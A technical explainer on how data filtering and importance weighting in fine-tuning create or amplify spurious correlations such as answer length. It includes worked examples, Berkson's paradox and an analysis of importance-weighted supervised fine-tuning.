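# How Data Curation and Reweighting Affect Spurious Correlations in Fine-Tuned Models

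## Spurious correlations, filtered data and importance weights

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a property of the data that does not make the label correct. Language models can learn such links during fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers usually remove the examples they judge poor, and some training methods give some of the remaining examples more weight than others. Either step changes which properties occur together in the data, and therefore what a model can learn to rely on.

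### A bird's background and an answer's length

The usual teaching example of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the dataset appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

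The label "waterbird" depends on the bird itself, so the bird's shape and plumage are core features. Water in the background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it; a duck in a forest is still a waterbird. A network can nevertheless score well by predicting "waterbird" whenever the background is water. A learned rule that relies on a spurious feature in this way is a shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) points out that much of the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably. It helps to distinguish the spurious feature, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which the model learns.

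Shortcuts are hard to notice because models that use them score well on ordinary tests. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

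Some spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data (real waterbirds spend their time near water). Others come from how the data is collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a photographer's signature that by chance appears only on the waterbird pictures. Spurious features that come from making a dataset are called artefacts. Sagawa and colleagues also worked with a textual artefact, in a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers where words such as "never" and "nothing" go with the label "contradiction". The survey attributes all correlations of this second kind to selection bias, meaning that the sampling process does not draw at random from the world. Quality filters are designed to select data in a non-random way.

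For language models, the standard example of a spurious correlation is answer length. When people choose the better of two answers, the chosen answer tends to be longer. The skew can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer on average, with most pairs close to equal in length. Length can also correlate with the quality of the texts themselves, whichever text people choose. *JudgmentBench* (2026) pairs texts generated to differ in quality, and the longer text was the better one 99.3% of the time. Always picking the longer text would have been more accurate than the human judges, who preferred the better text in 66.9% of cases.

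Length is harder to classify as spurious than a background, because extra words sometimes add substance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct whether it takes one line or several hundred words. The paper's standard is that length alone should not change the score when correctness stays fixed. By that standard, length is a spurious feature only to the extent that it exceeds what the answer needs.

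Formal definitions of spuriousness differ. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in deployment. This definition is precise but fits Waterbirds badly. The species fully determines the label, so the background adds no information to a perfect view of the bird, yet networks use the background anyway. The 2024 survey's definition is broader and covers both examples. It counts a correlation between the target and a feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Relevance therefore depends on the task, and if the goal were to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature.

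### Present in the data, used by the model, amplified by the model

Three questions about a correlation are separate: whether it is present in the data, whether a model uses it, and whether the model uses it more or less than the data warrant. Evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on another.

Presence is a matter of counting. For Waterbirds one tabulates labels against backgrounds, and no model is involved.

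Testing whether a model uses the correlation requires examples where the correlation does not hold. Researchers group the data by each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, the standard training run of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied the strength of the correlation on similar data and tested each network both on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey.

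| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The values in the right-hand column hardly change. All three networks had learned to recognise the birds, but in the networks trained on correlated data, the background overrode that knowledge whenever it was visible.

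In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against plain grey scored 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary pictures. This was about as bad as the network trained at 95% correlation, even though the fine-tuning images contained no scenery from which to learn a shortcut. The network may never have learned to ignore scenery. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but showing that there is one takes a second test, such as removing the background.

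*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured bias amplification by comparing the bias in a model's predictions with the bias in its training set. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison under tighter control. It turned some images into photographic negatives at different rates in two classes, for instance 30% of one class and 70% of the other. If the classes are the same size, 70% of the negatives belong to the second class, so a model that assigns 78% of them to that class amplifies the correlation by 8 percentage points. A score of zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, so a model with no amplification can still be biased.

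Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the classes had equal inversion rates, and so no bias to amplify, but consistent amplification at intermediate levels of bias. Amplification appeared mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class. These were small image classifiers, so the result only suggests that language models may behave similarly, but length is about as easy to recognise as any property of an answer. More directly, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model to get high scores from a second model fitted to human comparisons) greatly amplified a slight length skew in the comparisons.

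### Fine-tuning and its loss

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. For $N$ pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

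where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability it assigns to the answer. An answer with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69.

A language model produces an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

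Every token in an example answer counts toward the loss, including the marker that ends it. The model learns how long answers usually are from those markers. The loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that made an answer good from those that happened to appear alongside them. If the example answers are long, a model that fits them well will write long answers, whatever the reason for their length.

### Collecting, scoring, filtering, weighting

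Curation covers every choice about which examples enter the training set, starting with how they are collected. People can write the answers, but that is slow and expensive. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two ways to automate this: taking answers from a stronger model, or fine-tuning a model repeatedly on its own output. The reference model is the model that produced the answers before any filtering, or an approximation of it.

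Each answer is then scored by a person, a program that checks the final result, or a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to score answers. A filter keeps the answers that score well enough. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes training on curated or filtered data as the predominant form of SFT for large language models. Finally, a developer may weight the remaining examples unequally, so that an error on one counts more than an error on another.

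Filtering and weighting are closer than they look. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the removal of bad answers as a weighted form of SFT in which a rejected answer has weight zero. Write $\mu(z)$ for the probability of an example $z$, prompt and answer together, before filtering, and $a(z)$ for its acceptance rate, the probability that the filter keeps it. The filtered data then follow

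$$Q(z) = \frac{\mu(z)\,a(z)}{A},$$

where $A$ is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose that the collected answers are all correct, half of them long and half short, and that the filter keeps 90% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. Half of the answers survive, and 90% of the survivors are long.

### The importance-sampling identity

Importance weights in the classical sense are a way to undo such a distortion. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the data come from, $P$ the target distribution one would rather have trained on, and $\ell(z)$ the loss on an example. Then

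$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(z)] = \sum_z P(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[w(z)\,\ell(z)\big], \qquad w(z) = \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

The expected loss under the target equals the expected loss under the available data if each example is weighted by $P(z)/Q(z)$. The derivation only requires multiplying and dividing by $Q(z)$.

In the length example, if the target is the original even mix, a long answer gets weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a short one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model's average loss is 1 on long answers and 2 on short ones, the unweighted average on the filtered data is 1.1. The weighted average is 1.5, the same as on an even mix. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the weight for a selected example as the overall acceptance rate divided by that example's acceptance rate, which produces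 the same two weights. This formula assumes that selection depends only on the input. With a quality filter, selection also depends on the answer, so the formula must use the acceptance rate for the prompt and answer together.

The identity requires $Q(z)$ to be positive wherever $P(z)$ is, a condition that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls a "safe harbour". Reweighting can make rare examples count for more only if the filtered data contains some. If the filter had rejected every short answer, the weight on short answers would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no examples to apply it to.

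The other condition is that someone knows the ratio. This is easy in a simulation, because the researcher picks both distributions. In fine-tuning, nobody can write down the probability of an answer under an ideal target, so developers have to estimate or approximate the ratio. Kimura and Hino warn that these estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart, which is when a correction matters most. The weights 0.56 and 5 could be calculated only because the example has a single, known suspect feature and stated acceptance rates.

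### What unequal weights cost

Even with correct weights, a few examples may end up carrying most of the total. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when one example has all the weight. For 100 filtered answers, 90 long and 10 short, the weights above sum to 100 and their squares sum to about 278, so the effective sample size is 10,000/278, or about 36. The correction removes the skew, but the estimates are about as noisy as they would be with 36 equally weighted answers.

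Owen describes a simulation of a software project in which a badly chosen sampling distribution reduced the effective sample size of 10,000 samples to 4.9, with one sample holding 43% of the weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect effective sample size to a bound on how far a model's true error under the target distribution can exceed its weighted training error. The bound loosens as the effective sample size falls.

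The formula is still a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that it depends only on the weights, not on the examples or the quantity being averaged. The result would still be 36 if the ten short answers were nearly identical.

### Two purposes under one name

The identity holds for any target that the data cover, and it doesn't make $P$ fairer than $Q$. Weights can be chosen for a target in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label or with acceptance. The even mix of long and short answers is one such target. Another is the target behind the group weights in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data.

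Importance weights can also push training further towards what a filter or a model already favours. Importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg introduced, is an example. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its weight as the probability under the model being trained divided by the probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model wrote long and short answers equally often, and the model in training has already matched the filtered data, with 90% long answers. The ratio is then 1.8 for a long answer and 0.2 for a short one. These weights raise the long answers' share of the same 100 filtered answers from 90% to almost 99% of the total weight. The effective sample size is 92, much higher than the correction's 36, because it measures how even the weights are and not which answers they favour.

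Both practices are called "importance weighting". Kimura and Hino define the term broadly enough to cover both, as weighting by the importance of an example "in some sense", and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) places iw-SFT in the same lineage as classical importance sampling. Telling which purpose a method serves requires checking the numerator of its ratio, which may be a target chosen to break a known correlation or the probabilities the model already assigns.

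## How a quality filter creates or strengthens a correlation

A developer who knows what was in the pool and the filter's acceptance rates can calculate exactly how the filter changes the dataset.

### Acceptance rates as multipliers

By Bayes' rule, filtering multiplies the share of each kind of answer in the data by that kind's acceptance rate and divides it by the overall acceptance rate, as in the formula for $Q(z)$ above. If the filter keeps one kind at twice the rate of another, the ratio of the first to the second doubles, regardless of why the rates differ.

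Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers to questions with known solutions. Of these, 250 are short and correct, 250 are short and wrong, 250 are long and correct, and 250 are long and wrong, so length and correctness are uncorrelated. The filter's score depends mostly on correctness but partly on length.

| Kind of answer | In the pool | Acceptance rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 250 | 60% | 150 |
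| Correct, long | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Wrong, short | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Wrong, long | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

The filter raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 75%, as intended. It also raises the share of long answers from 50% to 65%, and a model that fits the kept answers well will write long answers about 65% of the time. The filter has created a spurious correlation between length and acceptance, because it passes 65% of long answers and only 35% of short ones, although both are equally often correct.

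If 60% of the answers in the pool had been long, and correctness were still unrelated to length, the same filter would have raised that share to about 74%. Filtering the trained model's new answers would multiply the ratio of long to short answers again.

### Berkson's paradox

The filter also creates a negative correlation between length and correctness, even though it favors long answers. In the pool, half of the short answers and half of the long ones were correct. Among the answers that survive the filter, 150 of the 175 short ones are correct (86%), compared with 225 of the 325 long ones (69%).

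This happens because a wrong answer usually passes the filter only if it has some other advantage, which here is length. Of the 125 wrong answers that passed, 100 were long. Short answers lacked that advantage, so those that passed were probably correct.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, so gallbladder disease can be more common among non-diabetic patients than in the general population, even if the two diseases are unrelated. In causal terms, admission is a "collider", a variable that two others both affect. Looking only at cases with one value of the collider can create a correlation between its causes.

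The size of the effect has a simple formula. The odds ratio is the odds that a long answer is correct divided by the odds that a short one is, and it equals 1 when length and correctness are unrelated. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, show that selection multiplies the odds ratio by a factor that depends on how the two causes interact. With two yes-or-no properties, and $a$ for the acceptance rates, their rule becomes

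$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{pool}} \times \frac{a_{\text{correct, long}}\; a_{\text{wrong, short}}}{a_{\text{correct, short}}\; a_{\text{wrong, long}}} = 1 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.375.$$

The fraction equals 1, and the filter creates no link between length and correctness, when length multiplies the acceptance rate by the same factor for correct and wrong answers. In the example, length adds 30 percentage points to both rates, which multiplies the rate by 1.5 for correct answers and by 4 for wrong ones. If the filter kept 15% of the wrong long answers instead of 40%, both factors would be 1.5, and 86% of the kept answers of either length would be correct. If it kept 10% of them, the link would reverse, with 90% of the kept long answers correct against 86% of the short ones. In the 15% case, long answers would still make up 60% of the kept data, so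 a filter can skew length without linking it to correctness.

The shortcut a model can learn therefore depends on what it is trained to predict. A model trained to tell accepted answers from rejected ones can learn to favor long answers, while a model trained only on accepted answers to predict which are correct can learn to favor short ones. Both shortcuts come from the same filter, and neither would work on the original pool.

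It is impossible to tell from the kept answers alone whether the filter created the link or the pool already had it; the rejected answers or the acceptance rates are also needed. The link is also harder to correct than the skew. Weighting each answer by a length factor times a correctness factor could bring long and short answers back to 50% each, and correct and wrong answers too. But the odds ratio would still be 0.375, because these factors cancel out of it. Gkatzionis and colleagues similarly warn that inverse probability weighting, which weights each case by one over its estimated chance of selection, is an inadequate correction if the model used to estimate those chances omits interactions.

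Collecting data can have the same effect as filtering it. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) applies the argument to a dataset of biographies. Date, place and gender all affect a person's access, which in turn affects who gets into the dataset. Gender and date can then be correlated in the biographies even if they are independent in the population, and a language model learns only from the biographies.

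### Instruction data scored by a language model

Studies of real filters rarely tabulate acceptance rates, but some report enough data to calculate a few. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) filtered Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 answers that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned the same base models separately on the full set, the filtered set and a random subset of Alpaca the same size as the filtered set.

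Filtering improved the answers of the larger models, which had 13 billion parameters. When three people compared answers to 160 prompts, the filtered-data model won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64 against the full-data model. Training on the filtered data also gave higher scores than training on the random subset on all four benchmarks. The rejected answers still had some value, though, since the smaller model scored 40.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with all the data, 38.8 with the filtered data and 36.9 with the random subset.

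The filter also changed the mix of topics. A keyword search found 718 coding examples in Alpaca, and the filter kept 85 of them. It accepted 11.8% of coding examples and 17.7% of all examples, so coding's share of the data fell by a third, from 1.4% to 0.9%. The smaller model trained on filtered data matched or beat the full-data model on 22 of 29 skills, but code generation was among the exceptions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uneven filtering, although the drop from 718 examples to 85 might have hurt coding even if its share had stayed the same. A perfectly accurate filter would also have reduced coding's share if the code in Alpaca was wrong more often than the prose, so the reduction doesn't show that ChatGPT was biased against code.

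The evidence suggests that the language model AlpaGasus used as a scorer does not reward length, unlike the filter in the worked example. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers scored only 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. With GPT-4 as judge, a model fine-tuned on only those 1,000 answers beat one trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring answers. It also beat a model trained on LIMA, 1,000 examples that people had picked and written by hand, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3%.

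Selecting for length made the model's answers on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 about three times as long as those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 may rate answers higher simply because they are long, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. They stopped the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the lengths about equal, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. People told to ignore length preferred it to the full-data model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. Training on a version of the 1,000 answers that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to improve their style and detail raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.2% to 6.0% and made the model's answers slightly shorter.

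In Alpaca, therefore, length was probably correlated with something useful, such as detail, and to that extent it wasn't spurious. Length was a less reliable sign of quality in Evol-Instruct, where the answers were better to begin with. There the model trained on the longest answers was still slightly ahead in direct comparisons, but the model trained on the highest-scored answers did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2.0 (4.3% against 4.1%) and was much less wordy. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence about how length affects the scores that current scorers give.

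### Classifiers trained on a reference collection

Developers often use a small classifier to select web pages for pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scoring every page of a web crawl with a large language model would cost too much. Some classifiers learn to imitate a large model's ratings, while others learn to distinguish a trusted reference collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of well-written answers, from ordinary web text. The developer keeps the highest-scoring documents.

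Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse the second type. If $p_H(x)$ is the probability of a document in the reference collection and $p_L(x)$ its probability in the web crawl, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x) + p_L(x)},$$

which rises with the ratio $p_H(x)/p_L(x)$. Any feature that is more common in the reference collection than on the web can therefore raise a document's score. Suppose that 80% of reference documents have section headings and only 10% of web pages do. Other things being equal, headings multiply the ratio by 8, whether or not the text under them is any good.

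Such filters nevertheless improve models. In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They conclude that the main benefit comes from removing bad documents. To score high, a document must be unlike most of the web as well as like the reference text. Their results contradict the usual explanation, that filtering helps because the filtered data resemble the reference collection. With two of the reference collections, strict filtering made the model worse at predicting the reference text than no filtering did.

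Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in a stronger sense. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, models trained on cleaner text mostly did better, even on the more damaged text, than models trained on that damaged text. They did not find this pattern when they ranked data by classifier score, which they take as a sign that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

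In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) directly tested how style affects the scores given by classifiers that imitate a large model's ratings. A language model rewrote 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and was told to change only the presentation, not the information. Three classifiers then rated the educational value of both versions on a scale of roughly 0 to 5.

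| Classifier | Average rise after rewriting | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

At the usual threshold of 3, each classifier accepted 5% to 7% of the rewritten documents after scoring the originals at 2 or lower. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because rewriting can also make a text clearer. Part of the problem seems to come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. Human annotators scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew those documents from the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary documents.

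### Whose writing the filters remove

Style and subject vary from writer to writer, so a filter that responds to them also changes whose text a model learns from. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

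In 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter's estimated probability that a text was high quality was 9 percentage points higher when the text was twice as long, holding topic and pronoun use fixed. It was 5 points lower for texts that used "I", "we" or "you". An article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Topic, pronouns and length together explained about a third of the variation in scores. The scores didn't match ratings of news sources for factual accuracy, so the filter couldn't replace fact-checking.

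*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites, using their creators' descriptions of themselves. It tested ten filters, some for quality and some for identifying English. Keeping only the 10% of pages that scored highest on a GPT-3-style filter retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. When only the lowest 10% were removed, 33% of home inspectors' pages were lost. Longer pages scored higher on all but one of the model-based filters. Many topics had a larger effect in the quality classifiers than other site characteristics, such as region.

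Although some differences favoured the powerful, nearly every filter passed individuals' pages more often than organisations', even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A filter's acceptance rates are hard to guess from its stated purpose, so it is safer to measure them.

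### When filtering stops paying

One way to avoid any distortion from filtering is to train on all the data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tried this for pretraining in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, a full pipeline with a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, with many passes over the data.

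With little computing power, the unfiltered data gave the worst results. But after enough training, it gave models with at least 330 million parameters a lower loss than any of the five filtered versions did. In the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered data showed no sign of catching up with four of the five filtered versions. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

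Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a large Common Crawl collection would outperform training on a filtered version only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

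Their explanation is that a large enough model can tell junk from ordinary text and keep what it learns from each separate. It couldn't do this with false statements in otherwise normal text. A model would presumably learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it read that often enough. Mohri and colleagues found few such errors when they searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

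They also derive a condition for when a filter helps. Suppose that a share $p$ of the relevant examples have the right label and that the filter accepts wrong examples at $r$ times the rate of right ones. After filtering, in their simplified model, the probability of the right label is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}.$$

Filtering helps only if $r$ is below 1, and it can't help much if $p$ is already close to 1. In the worked example, $p$ is 0.5. The filter accepts 25% of wrong answers and 75% of correct ones, so $r$ is one third and the formula gives 75%, as before. For short answers $r$ is 0.17 and for long ones it is 0.44, which gives the 86% and 69% from earlier. Berkson's paradox arises because the filter is better at removing wrong answers when they are short.

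The case for filtering is probably stronger in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Mohri and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, and their explanation depends on the model recognising bad data from its context. In the worked example, the model can't tell from the prompt whether a correct or a wrong answer will follow, so a model that fitted all 1,000 answers perfectly would be wrong half the time, however large it was. Improving the filter where it does worst would be better than dropping it. If it kept 15% of wrong long answers instead of 40%, correct answers would rise from 75% to 86% of the data, and the link between length and correctness would disappear.

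## Importance-weighted fine-tuning on filtered data

In the worked example, a model trained with plain SFT on the filtered answers writes long answers about 65% of the time. iw-SFT can raise that share with the same data. Qin and Springenberg designed it to bring SFT closer to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize reward. If the reward is a filter's approval, the model learns to write more of whatever the filter accepts most often.

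### SFT as a lower bound

Take a single prompt, and suppose that an answer earns a reward of 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 otherwise. The average reward for an answer $y$ is then its acceptance rate $a(y)$. A model that gives this answer with probability $p_\theta(y)$ has the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,a(y),$$

which is the share of the model's answers that the filter would accept. Reinforcement learning usually maximises $J$ by having the model write new answers and scoring them. SFT has only the old answers, which came from the reference model $\mu$. The importance-sampling identity expresses $J$ in terms of those:

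$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,a(y).$$

Qin and Springenberg then use the inequality $x \ge 1 + \log x$, which holds for every positive $x$. Applied to the ratio $p_\theta/\mu$, it gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,a(y)\left[1 + \log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = A + A\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(y)] - A\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log \mu(y)],$$

where $A$ is the overall acceptance rate and $Q$ the distribution of the filtered data, as before. Only the middle term depends on the model being trained. It is the log-probability of the filtered answers, which is exactly what SFT maximises. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the model's acceptance rate, even though it never uses a rejected answer.

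The bound is exact when the model matches the reference model, which makes the ratio 1 everywhere. It loosens as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. For example, the inequality replaces a ratio of 2 with 1.69 when the model gives an answer twice its reference probability, and a ratio of 0.1 with −1.30 when the model gives it a tenth.

In the worked example, the filter would accept 67% of the answers from a model that had copied the filtered data, while the bound guarantees only 60%. If a model wrote only long, correct answers, the filter would accept 90% of them, but the bound would be minus infinity. This is because the bound takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each kind of answer in the filtered data, and this model gives zero probability to the short and wrong answers that remain there. SFT therefore prevents the model from assigning zero probability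 to any kind of answer that passed the filter, even if that kind rarely passed.

### Weights that tighten the bound

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by inserting another distribution, $q$, before applying the same inequality:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\,a(y) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,a(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\left[1 + \log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

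While $q$ stays fixed, the model affects the right-hand side only through

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

This is the SFT objective with an importance weight of $q/\mu$ on each filtered answer. If $q$ equals $\mu$, all the weights are 1 and the method is plain SFT. If $q$ equals the current model, the bound is exact.

At that point the training step also points in the same direction as a step on $J$. The gradient of the weighted objective is proportional to $\sum_y \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\,a(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y)$, and when $q = p_\theta$ the fraction equals 1 and the sum is $\nabla J$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* derives the same gradient for reinforcement learning on old data. It also notes that if the current model gives a good answer very little probability, the weight is close to zero and the model learns that answer slowly. The paper's method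 therefore gives every good answer a weight of 1 and uses the importance ratio only for bad ones.

In practice, $q$ is a lagged copy of the model. It starts as the reference model, so all the weights start at 1, and the training program replaces it with the current model after a fixed number of steps, repeatedly. In the simulated robot experiments described below, Qin and Springenberg instead used a running average of the model's recent parameters.

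The weight on a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme. Suppose that $q$ gives every token of an answer 1.01 times the probability that $\mu$ does. An answer of 100 tokens then gets a weight of 2.7, and one of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000. The effective sample size could then fall sharply.

Qin and Springenberg control this in two ways. Clipping puts an upper and a lower limit on the ratio for each token, and on the weight of the whole answer. Smoothing shrinks each token's contribution before multiplying:

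$$w(y) = \exp\Big(\sum_i g(\rho_i)\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \log q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \mu(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

With $g(\rho) = k\rho$, the weight becomes $(q/\mu)^k$. Setting $k = 0.1$ would reduce the 1,000-token answer's weight from 21,000 to 2.7, and setting $k = 0$ gives plain SFT.

The product may itself favour long answers. Training raises the probability of the training answers, so most of their tokens become more probable under $q$ than under $\mu$. A long answer has more such tokens and can gain weight from its length alone. Qin and Springenberg mention that the log ratio could be averaged over an answer's tokens, which would remove most of this effect.

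For their language model, they used $g(x) = 0.1 \times \mathrm{clip}(x, 0.2, 1.8)$. If $x$ is the logarithm of the ratio, as written, every token's contribution is positive, so an answer's weight would grow with each token regardless of $q$. The limits are centred on 1, which suggests that they were meant to clip the ratio itself. Each token would then multiply the weight by between 0.85 and 1.06.

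### The two-armed example

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the difference between SFT and iw-SFT with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives the same reward half the time and otherwise nothing. The reference policy picks each lever equally often. In 100 pulls, it gets a reward about 50 times from the right lever and 25 times from the left, and the filter keeps only those pulls.

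SFT copies these proportions, so it picks the right lever two thirds of the time. Its average reward is $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$, which is above the reference policy's 3/4 but below the maximum of 1.

If $q$ is the SFT policy, a success on the right gets the weight $\frac{2/3}{1/2} = \frac{4}{3}$, and a success on the left gets $\frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$. The 50 successes on the right then count as 66.7 and the 25 on the left as 16.7, so the retrained policy picks the right lever 80% of the time. Updating $q$ and retraining twice more gives 89% and then 94%. In a numerical experiment, iw-SFT converged on the right lever.

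Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. The information comes from comparing the filtered data with the reference policy. The levers were equally common before filtering, but the right one was twice as common afterwards, so the left one must have succeeded half as often. The filtered data alone couldn't show this, because a reference policy that simply preferred the right lever might have produced the same successes.

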